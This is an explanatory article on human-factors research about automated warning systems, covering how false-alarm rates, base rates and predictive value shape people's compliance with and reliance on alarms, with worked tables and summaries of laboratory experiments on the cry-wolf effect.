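# How false-alarm rates affect human response to automated warning systems

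## What an alarm's false-alarm rate tells you

An automated warning system checks a stream of cases, such as heartbeats, aircraft tracks or suitcases on a belt, and signals when one looks dangerous. Examples include smoke detectors, hospital monitors, collision warnings in cars and software that scans computer networks for intruders. All of them miss some real dangers and sound for some harmless cases, and a person usually has to decide how to respond. Engineers try to reduce false alarms, partly because people who hear too many stop responding. Do people actually respond better when a system gives fewer false alarms?

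"Fewer false alarms" is a vague phrase, and terms from the study of detection make it more precise. A warning system's *hit rate* is the share of real events that set off the alarm, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that set it off. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) defines both terms this way. Both rates describe the machine alone, regardless of who hears the alarm.

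A designer can trade misses against false alarms by moving the *threshold*, the strength of evidence at which the system sounds the alarm. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested student pilots using an imperfect collision alert with two different thresholds. In each condition, 80 aircraft crossed the display, 46 of them on a conflicting course. At the higher threshold, the alert sounded for 36 of the conflicts (a hit rate of 78%) and 10 of the 34 harmless aircraft (a false-alarm rate of 29%). At the lower threshold, it sounded for 42 of the conflicts (91%) and 16 of the harmless aircraft (47%). Designers typically choose a low threshold because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm.

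An engineer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, which also loses some hits, or by building a more sensitive detector, which distinguishes dangerous cases from harmless ones better and need not lose any hits. People may respond differently to these two changes.

### From the false-alarm rate to the chance that an alarm is true

Someone who hears an alarm wants to know its *predictive value*, the probability that the alarm is true. This depends on both the machine and the *base rate*, which is how often the real event occurs among all the cases watched.

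Write p for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Real events make up a share p of all cases, and a share h of those set off the alarm, so true alarms come to ph of all cases. Harmless cases make up the remaining 1 − p, and a share f of those set it off, so false alarms come to (1 − p)f. The predictive value is the true alarms divided by all the alarms:

predictive value = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

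Take a million cases with 100 real events among them, a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real events | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless cases | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The system gives 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Its predictive value is 95 out of 10,094, or 0.94%, so more than 99 in every 100 alarms are false. This happens because harmless cases are so much more common than real events that false alarms on just 1% of them far outnumber the true alarms.

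A better hit rate would hardly help. If the system caught all 100 events, its predictive value would rise only to 0.99%. To make even half of the alarms true, the engineer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.0095%, roughly a hundredth of its original value. Predictive value would also rise if the system monitored a population in which real events were more common. With the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, it is about 9% when one case in a thousand is real, 49% when one in a hundred is, and 91% when one in ten is.

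By the 1990s, engineers had cheap, reliable radar and good algorithms for recognising an imminent rear-end crash. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, argued that drivers might still dislike the resulting warnings because the base rate of collisions is so low. Even if a system has a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate, only a small proportion of its alarms will come before a real collision. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) had made the same point about very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

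The system is rarely wrong when it stays silent. In the table, it is silent 989,906 times and wrong in five of those cases, or about one in 198,000. The probability that nothing is wrong when the system is silent is called the *negative predictive value*, and it tends to rise as the base rate falls. When a danger is rare, people therefore have reason to doubt a system's alarms but largely trust the same system's silence.

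### Why "99% accurate" misleads

The machine in the table classifies 989,996 of a million cases correctly, so it is about 99% accurate. A disconnected alarm would miss all 100 events but get the other 999,900 cases right, making it 99.99% accurate. When real events are rare, accuracy almost entirely measures how often the system is right about harmless cases, so a buyer learns almost nothing from it about what to do when the alarm sounds.

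Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives a medical example. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it detects every case but wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, the chance that they have the disease is about 9%, because testing 1,000 people produces about 11 positives and only one of those people is ill. People who guess near 99% commit the *base-rate fallacy* by focusing on the test result and neglecting how rare the disease is.

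The result in that example depends heavily on the person being picked at random. A patient who walks into the clinic with a distinctive rash and a high fever belongs to a group in which the disease is much more common, so the same positive result is much more likely to be correct. A predictive value measured in one place therefore does not carry over to another, even for an identical device.

### Two quantities with one name

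In the worked example, the false-alarm rate is 1%, but 99% of alarms are false. Many writers call both figures the "false alarm rate", and a reader who confuses them will be wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

The confusion is common among specialists. In a correction entitled *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), a group of weather researchers conceded that they had used the wrong term in an earlier article. By their field's accepted definitions, the "rate" is the share of harmless cases that set off a warning, and the "ratio" is the share of warnings that are false. They surveyed articles from the American Meteorological Society's journals between 2001 and 2007 and found that 10 of the 26 that used the terms did so inconsistently with these definitions. The title of Stovitz, Thompson and Demmer (2021), *Beware of the Differing Definitions for the False-Positive Rate*, suggests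 that medicine has the same problem. Even Wickens and Colcombe write that a low base rate will raise the false alarm rate if the designer also wants few misses. That is true of the share of alarms that are false, but at a given threshold it cannot be true of the false-alarm rate as defined here, which is a fraction of the harmless cases only.

In real systems, the false-alarm rate can differ widely from the share of alarms that are false. Scientific American reports that when Welsh police ran face-recognition software on about 170,000 football fans in Cardiff in 2017, the software flagged 2,470 people, 2,297 of them wrongly. So 93% of the alarms were false, though the false-alarm rate was only about 1.4%. The student pilots' cockpit alert, at its higher threshold, sounded for 29% of harmless aircraft, yet 78% of its alarms were true because more than half of the aircraft were on a conflicting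 course.

Below, "false-alarm rate" always means the share of harmless cases that set off the alarm. Where a study instead measured the share of alarms that are false, its results are described in those words.

### What people do with alarms

People probably respond to the predictive value rather than the false-alarm rate. Manzey and colleagues assume that operators can roughly learn the predictive value from experience, but not the hit rate or the false-alarm rate. This seems right, because a nurse can notice that most of today's alarms were false but can't practically count all the normal heartbeats for which the monitor rightly stayed silent. If so, a lower false-alarm rate changes behaviour mainly by raising the predictive value, and when the base rate is very low, even a large improvement may leave the predictive value so low that nobody notices the change.

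Suppose someone cannot check an alarm with predictive value v, and that she gains B by acting on a true alarm and loses C by acting on a false one. She does best to act whenever vB is greater than (1 − v)C, or equivalently when v is greater than C/(B + C). If the loss from leaving a building needlessly is a thousandth of the gain from leaving during a fire, she should leave for any fire alarm with a predictive value above about 0.1%. The alarm in the table is false 99 times in 100, so its predictive value is 1%, well above that threshold. Whether ignoring an alarm is a mistake therefore depends on B and C as well as on its predictive value. The calculation also implies that she should act on every alarm with the same v, B and C or on none of them, but laboratory experiments show that people seldom do this.

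The warnings researcher Joachim Meyer proposed distinguishing two kinds of response to an alarm. *Compliance* is acting as the alarm directs when it sounds, and *reliance* is taking no action while it is silent. A driver who brakes at a collision warning is complying with it. A driver who looks down to change the radio station, confident that the warning would sound if anything were wrong, is relying on it. Meyer tentatively suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), based on an experiment in which students judged visual signals with the help of a warning light. He then developed it into a general analysis in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

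The distinction between compliance and reliance matters because false alarms should lower compliance, while misses should lower reliance. If so, an engineer who raises the threshold leads people to trust the alarm more when it sounds but trust its silence less, since it now misses more. A more sensitive detector can increase the first kind of trust without reducing the second. Researchers disagree about how cleanly the two responses separate in practice. Manzey and colleagues list several experiments that support Meyer and several others in which false alarms affected reliance as well as compliance.

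The best-known failure of compliance is the *cry-wolf effect*, in which people respond more slowly or less often to alarms after many false ones. The name comes from the fable of the shepherd boy, and researchers usually cite psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984) for it. A household example is the smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast. Many people disable the detector, according to the Statistics.com article *False Positive Rate*, which leaves them with no warning of a real fire either. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in a review of how people use automation, call such neglect *disuse*. They say that false alarms commonly cause it, often because whoever set the threshold did not consider the base rate.

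The effect is not universal, however. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) states that, for natural hazards, a high share of false alarms makes warnings less effective over time at getting people to act in advance. But *Reconsidering The "Conventional Wisdom" Of The Relationship Between False Alarms And Risk Beliefs* asked people about their experience of false weather alarms, and its data did not fit the expectation that people with such experience would come to see the danger as less severe. Its participants also strongly agreed that they wanted warnings. These results concern beliefs rather than what people did when a siren sounded, but they are still a reason to look at behaviour case by case.

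People can also trust a warning system too much. *Complacency* is checking a trusted system less than its actual error rate warrants. For example, a driver whose blind-spot warning has never been wrong in a year may stop turning his head before changing lanes. It is sensible to check a system less when it makes fewer errors, and this becomes complacency only if the checking falls further than the errors did. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

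*Automation bias* is following a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or without checking the other evidence available. A driver shows it by following the navigation system past a "road closed" sign. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link this bias to incorrect advice and study missing advice separately. They look at the automation's first failure after a long run of correct performance. A false alarm from a very good system will usually come after such a run.

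### The two claims

People can often *cross-check* an alarm, comparing it with independent information before they decide whether to obey or ignore it. A guard can look at the camera picture, and a pilot can look out of the window. Some alarms can't be cross-checked, and Manzey and colleagues give the examples of a remote smoke detector and an in-flight icing alert. Cross-checking takes time away from other work, so people have a reason to skip it once they think they know whether the alarm is real.

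This suggests that when a warning system gives fewer false alarms, people check less and are then more likely to act on each false alarm that remains.

Neither is obvious. The claim about checking may well hold only for systems that are already fairly good. Before running their experiments, Manzey and colleagues predicted that people would cross-check most when half of all alarms were true, and least when 10% or 90% were, because there is little doubt to resolve at either extreme. If they were right, raising the predictive value from 10% to 50% would make people check more, because at 10% they dismiss most alarms without checking. Raising it beyond 50% would make them check less. The alarm in the table would reach 50% if its false-alarm rate fell to about a hundredth of its current value.

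The share of the remaining false alarms that people act on is the best evidence of how they respond to them. Overall compliance can rise because people respond to more true alarms, even if they still catch the false ones by cross-checking. If people do become more likely to act on each false alarm, the total number of mistaken actions may not increase, because there are also fewer false alarms. The total depends on whether that likelihood rises faster than the number of false alarms falls.

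## How fewer false alarms can lead to more mistaken action

A *mistaken action* is something a person does because of a false alarm, such as evacuating a building that isn't on fire. Over N cases, the expected number of mistaken actions is

mistaken actions = N(1 − p) × f × a

where p and f are the base rate and false-alarm rate, as before, and a is the chance that the person acts on any given false alarm. The total rises only if a grows by a larger factor than f shrinks.

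Suppose the false-alarm rate falls to a tenth of its old value. If the share of false alarms people act on rises from 5% to 20%, mistaken actions fall by 60%. If it rises from 5% to 80%, they increase by 60%. Because that share can't exceed 100%, a tenfold cut can increase mistaken actions only if people previously acted on fewer than 10% of false alarms.

### Matching and extreme responding

How much *a* rises depends on how people respond to the alarms' predictive value. Manzey and colleagues describe two patterns from earlier research. In *probability matching*, people act on roughly the share of alarms they believe to be true, so someone told that 80% of alarms are correct acts on about 80% of them. In *extreme responding*, people act on every alarm or on none, depending on whether the predictive value exceeds some cut-off.

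The table below applies both patterns to the earlier example of a million cases with 100 real events. The hit rate stays at 95%, so there are always 95 true alarms. The extreme responder acts only when the predictive value exceeds 30%, and neither responder can cross-check the alarms.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Predictive value | Matcher: mistaken actions | Matcher: real events acted on | Extreme responder: mistaken actions | Extreme responder: real events acted on |
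|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% | 87 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% | 49 | 46 | 100 | 95 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% | 9 | 86 | 10 | 95 |

From the top row to the bottom one, the matcher becomes about 96 times as likely to act on a given false alarm, yet it makes fewer mistakes at every step. It always acts on 95 alarms in total (the number of alarms times the share that are true), so a better system only changes how many of those 95 are real. The drop in mistakes can be very small at first. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% makes the matcher about nine times as likely to act on each false alarm, which nearly cancels the tenfold cut in false alarms.

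The extreme responder takes no mistaken actions with the two worst systems, but takes 100 with a system that has a hundredth of the original false-alarm rate. The number jumps from zero to about 222 when the false-alarm rate falls just below about 0.022%, where the predictive value passes 30%. Further improvements reduce it.

The total number of mistaken actions can rise without a sharp cut-off if the chance of acting grows more steeply than the predictive value does. If someone's chance of acting equals the square of the predictive value, for example, the four systems produce about 1, 8, 24 and 8 mistaken actions.

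### When it makes sense to act

The 100 mistaken actions come with responses to 95 real events. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistaken action does compared with a missed event. A sensible person would use the same comparison to set the cut-off for responding.

The rule for acting given earlier, v > C/(B + C), comes from comparing four outcomes. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the version that Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer devised for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient when no further test is available. Let U₁ be the value of acting when the danger is real, U₂ of acting when it isn't, U₃ of doing nothing when it is real, and U₄ of doing nothing when it isn't. With predictive value v, acting is worth vU₁ + (1 − v)U₂ on average, and doing nothing is worth vU₃ + (1 − v)U₄. Acting is better when

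v(U₁ − U₃) > (1 − v)(U₄ − U₂)

The difference U₁ − U₃ is B, the loss from ignoring a real event, and U₄ − U₂ is C, the loss from a mistaken action. Rearranging gives the rule.

The same rule can be used to infer from a person's cut-off how harmful they consider a missed event relative to a mistaken action. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He must consider a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, a cut-off of 30% makes sense for someone who considers ignoring a real event about 2.3 times as harmful as a mistaken action.

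With those costs, the extreme responder ignores all 100 real events under either of the two worst systems and loses 700 units. With the system that has a 0.01% false-alarm rate, the 100 mistaken actions cost 300 units and the five events the system misses cost 35, so the total is 335. The person now takes 100 mistaken actions instead of none, but loses less than half as much. Even at the worst point, with 222 mistaken actions, the total is 700, the same as when the person never acted. As long as people apply the right cut-off, an improvement that makes them start acting never leaves them worse off on average, however many mistaken actions it brings.

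Matching costs more than ignoring every alarm from the worst system (about 980 units versus 700) and more than acting on every alarm from the best one (about 125 versus 65).

B and C are hard to estimate in practice. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) lists reasons that residents have given for not evacuating, including travel expenses, dangers on the highway and losses from looting, all of which belong in C. B depends on how much acting helps. If leaving home averts only half the expected loss, B is half as large and the cut-off rises from 30% to 46% in the example. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that a patient may weigh harm from a treatment more heavily than the same harm from the disease, which raises the cut-off further. They also concede that doctors' actual cut-offs have often been so far from the calculated ones that few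 clinicians use the model. The rule is therefore a standard for judging behaviour, but it may not predict it well.

### When extra mistakes do harm

The reassuring result above fails if people trust the alarm more than its predictive value warrants. Suppose someone using the system with a 0.1% false-alarm rate believes that only 0.1% of its alarms are false, when in fact 91% are. If she acts on every alarm, she loses 3,000 units through 1,000 mistaken actions and another 35 through the system's five misses. She would have lost only 700 with the system turned off. Wickens and Colcombe cite experiments in which people made a milder version of this error by continuing to depend on diagnostic aids that were less than about 75% reliable, even when they would have done better to ignore them.

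Extra mistakes are also harmful when a single one is catastrophic. If a mistaken action does 10,000 times as much harm as ignoring a real event, operators should act only when at least 99.99% of alarms are true. A system that gives 95 true alarms per million cases would meet that standard only if it gave no more than about one false alarm per hundred million harmless cases. The best system in the table falls far short, though nine in ten of its alarms are true. An operator who finds that convincing would take ten catastrophic actions per million cases, whereas an operator who ignores the worst system would take none. A false warning of nuclear attack is the extreme case, but the problem also arises outside war. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, points out that a false alert of a major terrorist attack could set off a mass evacuation, which itself puts lives at risk. In *On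 Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, she argues that settling the trade-off between false alerts and misses requires a value judgement.

### A better sensor or a higher threshold

So far the hit rate has stayed at 95% while the false-alarm rate fell, which requires a better sensor. If an engineer only raises the threshold, the hit rate falls too.

Signal detection theory treats each case as producing a score, and the alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses a simple version in which the scores of harmless cases and real events follow bell curves of the same width, with the curve for real events further up the scale. The distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, written d′, measures how well the sensor tells real events from harmless cases. At d′ = 0, it can't tell them apart.

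If d′ is 3, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average score of harmless cases gives a false-alarm rate of 1% and catches about 75% of real events. To cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the engineer has to raise the threshold to 3.09, slightly above the average score of a real event, so the hit rate drops to 46%. The next table continues this calculation for the same million cases.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | True alarms | False alarms | Predictive value |
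|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 75 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 46% | 46 | 1,000 | 4.4% |
| 0.01% | 24% | 24 | 100 | 19% |
| 0.001% | 10% | 10 | 10 | 51% |

The higher threshold makes the alarm more believable. By the last row, half the alarms are true, and the extreme responder starts to act on them. But she acts on ten real events and ten false alarms, and the system gives no alarm for the other 90 events. With the loss values used above, she loses about 660 units in total, only slightly less than the 700 she would lose by ignoring every alarm. With the better sensor at the same false-alarm rate, she would lose 65. To keep the hit rate at 95% while lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.001%, the engineer would have to increase d′ from about 4 to about 5.9.

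Someone who watches only the alarms could easily confuse the two changes, since both reduce false alarms and increase the share of alarms that are true. The changes differ in how many events the machine misses, which is hard to notice. In the last row of the table, the machine misses nine-tenths of the events, yet an event occurs in only about one of every 11,000 cases in which it stays silent. The pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments had a better chance of noticing misses because conflicts were so common. When their cockpit alert stayed silent, the aircraft was on a conflicting course 29% of the time at the higher threshold and 18% at the lower one. At the lower threshold, pilots complied less with the alert but did better at their concurrent flying task, and the researchers concluded that the drawbacks of miss-prone systems justify some extra false alarms.

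### Models that include the human

If people's responses depend on the threshold, an engineer can't choose the best threshold by studying the machine alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, made this point about control rooms, flight decks and automated factories. They modelled the human and the machine as two detectors that watch the same process through noisy channels and whose errors partly coincide. When the machine raises an alarm, the human examines the data and confirms or rejects it. Sorkin and Woods showed that the threshold designers usually pick, which gives the machine its best balance of hits and false alarms, is not the best one for the pair. Performance could improve greatly if designers took the operator's workload into account. According to Wickens and Colcombe, the analysis implies that the pair may outperform the human alone only when the machine's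 false-alarm rate is fairly low.

The same approach shows what a sensible person should do when cross-checking. The 2019 paper on responsibility describes the rule: after an alarm, the person should judge her own evidence by a standard that depends on the alarm's predictive value. She should act if what she sees is more than

((1 − v)/v) × (C/B)

times as likely with a real event as with a harmless case. A higher predictive value lowers this bar. Suppose her own look at the data has a d′ of 2, and that her errors are independent of the machine's. With the 95% hit rate and the 3-to-7 costs used before, the rule gives these results.

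| False-alarm rate | How many times likelier her evidence must be | Chance she acts on a given false alarm | Mistaken actions | Real events acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | 0.2% | 18 | 17 |
| 0.1% | 4.5 | 4% | 40 | 57 |
| 0.01% | 0.45 | 27% | 27 | 87 |
| 0.001% | 0.045 | 71% | 7 | 94 |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% more than doubles the operator's mistaken actions, even though she checks every alarm and weighs the evidence perfectly. It also more than triples the number of real events she acts on, and her total loss falls from about 630 units to 420. With the best system, she acts on 71% of false alarms because she needs strong evidence to dismiss an alarm. So a rise in the chance of acting on a false alarm shows complacency or automation bias only if it exceeds what the alarms' predictive value justifies.

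The assumption that the guard's errors are independent of the software's is optimistic. A shadow that the software flags as a weapon may well look like one to the guard, and the more their errors overlap, as they partly do in Sorkin and Woods's model, the less she can correct the software's errors by checking for herself.

*Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986) also accounts for people's memory of past alerts and the time they have to respond. Its model combines the signals, people's response given that memory, and the consequences. A lower threshold gives people more time before the danger arrives, but it also strengthens the cry-wolf effect. In a later account that uses the example of a smoke alarm, Paté-Cornell therefore recommends a level at which people will still respond and have enough time to do so.

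Suppose a very sensitive fire alarm gives ten false alerts a year and residents leave the building for 20% of alerts. If lowering its sensitivity cuts false alerts to four a year and residents then leave for 80% of alerts, each resident leaves needlessly 3.2 times a year on average instead of twice. The less sensitive alarm also gives a shorter warning in a real fire. If that warning saves three-quarters of those who respond, while the longer one saved them all, the alarm now protects 60% of residents, up from 20%, and most people would accept about one more needless evacuation a year for that protection.

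People may also respond to a larger share of alarms when there are fewer because they have time to. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), which is about judges who receive algorithmic risk predictions, distinguishes a model in which the judge can respond to only a limited number of "high risk" predictions from one in which the judge responds less because the predictions seem inaccurate. This distinction matters for the total number of mistaken actions. If an overworked guard can act on only 50 alarms per million cases and picks them at random, his mistaken actions across the four systems in the first table fall from about 50 to 46, 26 and 5, even though his chance of acting on any given false alarm rises. The total can rise only if people act more often overall, which a fixed limit on their time prevents.

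Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked out the best threshold for weather warnings when the public dislikes false ones. They use the fable as an example. If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour by running to the hillside, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, responding costs $60 and saves $600 if there is a wolf. The boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf exceeds 10%, even though up to 90% of his warnings might be false. The villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false warnings. (Roulston and Smith's rule is to act when the probability exceeds C/L, where L is the whole loss. This agrees with the rule above because their villagers pay C even when the wolf is real, so B is L − C.)

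Roulston and Smith model a public intolerant of false alarms by making compliance depend on the probability at which forecasters issue a warning. In the simplest version, the share of people who comply equals that threshold, so 10% comply if forecasters warn whenever the chance of a storm exceeds 10%, and 60% comply if they warn only above 60%. This version also assumes that every forecast probability from 0 to 100% is equally common. When protection costs little relative to the loss, the best threshold would be close to zero if everyone complied, but it is 1/√3, or about 58%, for this intolerant public. The UK Met Office was then using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which would be far too high if everyone complied.

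In this model, raising the warning threshold from 10% to 33% cuts the number of false warnings over 1,000 days from about 405 to 222. But compliance rises from 10% to 33%, so the average person acts on 74 false warnings instead of about 40, and on 148 real events instead of 50. Mistaken actions fall again as the threshold rises above 33%, reaching 52 at the optimal threshold, where the person acts on 192 real events. A forecaster could also keep mistaken actions low by warning so often that nobody listened.

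Forecast probabilities are not all equally common in severe weather, so Roulston and Smith also tried a version in which confident forecasts are rare. In this version, compliance equals the warning threshold raised to a power λ, which measures intolerance of false alarms. At λ = 0, everyone always complies. Allowing for the public's reaction helps most when people are only mildly intolerant. With λ around 0.2, confident forecasts fairly common and protection costing 1% of the loss, raising the threshold from 1% to about 30% cuts the total cost by more than half. They estimated that the Met Office's 60% threshold implies a λ above 1, and perhaps above 3 for rare events. At those values the saving is under 5%, because the public responds only to near-certain forecasts, which are very rare.

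Roulston and Smith preferred that forecasters publish the probability and let people apply their own cut-offs, since any warning without a probability relies on an unstated guess about the public's costs and patience. They had no data to estimate λ, and they acknowledged that how compliance depends on the warning threshold was poorly understood.

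## Laboratory experiments with alarms of known reliability

In a laboratory, researchers can fix an alarm's predictive value, tell people what it is, and count how often they obey, ignore or check the alarm. Manzey and colleagues did this in four experiments with 256 students, using alarms with predictive values of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

Each student ran a simulated chemical plant. About six times a minute, a container of product reached a control station, where an automatic system showed a green light if the quality seemed acceptable and a red light if it didn't. The student then had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, and part of the student's pay depended on the total. Meanwhile, the student solved subtraction problems to order chemicals, earning 1.5 points per correct order. Everyone first practised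 on 100 containers with feedback, then saw a table of how often the system was right and wrong.

The system had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 40% in every group. The researchers varied the predictive value by changing the base rate of faulty containers, from 5% in one group to 81% in another. Their results therefore show how people treat alarms that are more often true, but don't directly show what happens when an engineer lowers the false-alarm rate.

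### When nobody could check

In the first experiment, 56 students could not check the warning lights against other information. By the second half, they acted on about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and on nearly all of them when 70% or 90% were true. Between 10% and 70%, the average response rate also rose with the share of true alarms, much as probability matching would predict.

Few students behaved like the average, however. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 acted on some of them, and three acted on all of them. Most of the 16 who acted on some alarms responded more often than matching predicts. In the 50% group, for example, these students acted on 66% of alarms. The group averages resembled matching because they combined students who ignored almost every alarm with students who responded too often.

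Both kinds of error carried the same penalty, so the best strategy was to act only on alarms with a predictive value above 50%. In the group whose alarms were true 10% of the time, a student who ignored nearly all of them showed an extreme cry-wolf effect and earned more points than one who responded to about 10% of them.

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), Bliss gave 138 students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time while they worked on other tasks. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, and about 10% responded to all or none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the other task changed response rates only modestly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton reported the same pattern in a 1995 journal article. If ignoring a true alarm is as bad as responding to a false one, matching can be worse than responding to every alarm. When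 75% of alarms are true, someone who responds to a random 75% of them decides correctly 62.5% of the time, while someone who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time.

The Berlin students may have matched less because they had seen an exact table of the system's errors, which made the better strategy easier to find. Whether participants can check alarms also matters. According to Manzey and colleagues, Bliss later reviewed his own experiments and found all-or-none responding in at most 12% of participants who could check alarms, but in up to 52% of those who couldn't.

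Predictive value also affects how fast people respond. In the 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but much more slowly when only 25% were.

The first Berlin experiment allows a rough estimate of mistaken actions. In the table below, the average response rates for the middle groups are calculated from the number of students using each strategy and the response rates of those who acted on some alarms. The last column shows a hypothetical case in which 5% of containers are still faulty and the hit rate is still 80%, but each predictive value is reached by lowering the false-alarm rate instead. This assumes that people respond to a given predictive value in the same way however it is reached.

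| Predictive value | Share of alarms acted on | False alarms per 100 containers | Mistaken actions per 100 containers | Mistaken actions if only the false-alarm rate changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 38 | 6 | 6 |
| 30% | about 30% | 33 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 50% | about 47% | 27 | 13 | 1.9 |
| 70% | about 93% | 18 | 17 | 1.6 |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 8 | 8 | 0.4 |

As the predictive value rose from 10% to 70%, false alarms halved but mistaken actions almost tripled. This increase depended on the higher base rate. Without it, a better detector would have had to cut false alarms from 38 to fewer than two per 100 containers to reach 70%, and mistaken actions would have fallen at every step. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people act on a larger share of false alarms when alarms are more often true, but it gives no reason to think that a lower false-alarm rate would have increased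 total mistaken actions.

### When people could cross-check

In the second experiment, 80 new students could check a container by opening a heat image of it, which always showed whether the container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order chemicals.

Students checked most alarms in all four groups where 10% to 70% of alarms were true, although Manzey and colleagues had predicted that checking would peak at 50%. Checking fell sharply only in the 90% group, where students most often acted without checking. Only about five of the 16 students in that group did so for nearly every alarm. Each of the others acted without checking on between 23% and 82% of alarms and checked the rest.

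The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Of the 32 students with the two least reliable alarms, only two ignored more than half of them. As a result, students made better decisions with the less reliable alarms. They were right after 98% of alarms in the 10% group and 95% in the 30% group, but only 82% in the 70% group and 87% in the 90% group. In the 90% group, 13% of decisions were wrong though only 10% of alarms were false, so students must have let some faulty containers pass after true alarms.

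In the third experiment, 60 students had to inspect both temperature and pressure, which slowed each check to about 14 seconds. They checked slightly less overall, but the pattern stayed the same. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students had the eight-second check but also had to operate valves to replace coolant. This extra work changed their behaviour much more than the slower check had. The next table shows the most common response to an alarm in each experiment.

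| Predictive value | No check possible | 8-second check | 14-second check | 8-second check and extra task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore | Check | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | Ignore | Check | Check | Check |
| 50% | About evenly split | Check | Check | Check |
| 70% | Act | Check | Check | Act |
| 90% | Act | Act | Act | Act |

The claim that people check less when alarms are more often true therefore holds only for fairly reliable alarms. Students who weren't too busy kept checking until the predictive value passed 70%. Busy students already acted on most alarms without checking at 70%. Many real alarms have predictive values well below 50%, where raising the value might not reduce checking. For very busy people, it might increase checking, as it did between 10% and 30% in the fourth experiment.

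The points available suggest that students who skipped checks at a predictive value of 90% were using their time sensibly, not being complacent, and that those who kept checking were too careful. In the first experiment, students with unreliable alarms completed about 75 orders in 13 minutes, so they could earn a little over one point by ordering during the eight seconds a check took. A check gained four points whenever it corrected a wrong decision. At 90%, acting without checking is wrong one time in ten, so a check gained only about 0.4 points on average, less than ordering would have earned in the same time. At 70%, a check gained 1.2 points on average, about the same as ordering.

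The same calculation applies at 10%, where ignoring an alarm was wrong only one time in ten. Students kept checking those alarms anyway, which Manzey and colleagues call "over-checking". Students whose alarms had predictive values of 50% or less completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 when checking was impossible. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students considered missing a faulty container worse than reworking a good one, even though the two errors counted equally in the scoring, perhaps because the story about a chemical plant made misses seem dangerous. People may also generally prefer following a machine's advice to ignoring it.

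### Whether false alarms also reduce reliance

According to Meyer, false alarms should lower compliance but not reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this by varying the false-alarm rate. Their report, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, preceded their 2007 journal article of the same name.

Thirty-two undergraduates used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key if the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials that counted. One group worked without an alarm, and another had a perfect one. A third group had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 harmless trials, a false-alarm rate of 80% and a predictive value of 56%. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

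The false alarms reduced compliance. Students who received them took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alarms, probably because they checked the gauge first, while students with the perfect alarm took 0.41 seconds. Students who received false alarms still acted on 35% of them (about 11 of the 32). They also distinguished failures from harmless trials less well than students who had no alarm.

Reliance also fell. In trials with no failure and no alarm, students with the false-alarm-prone system tracked the target less accurately than those with the perfect one, apparently because they kept checking the gauge, even though their alarm never missed a failure. By contrast, students whose alarm often missed failures trusted it fully when it sounded, acting on every true alarm in 0.37 seconds on average.

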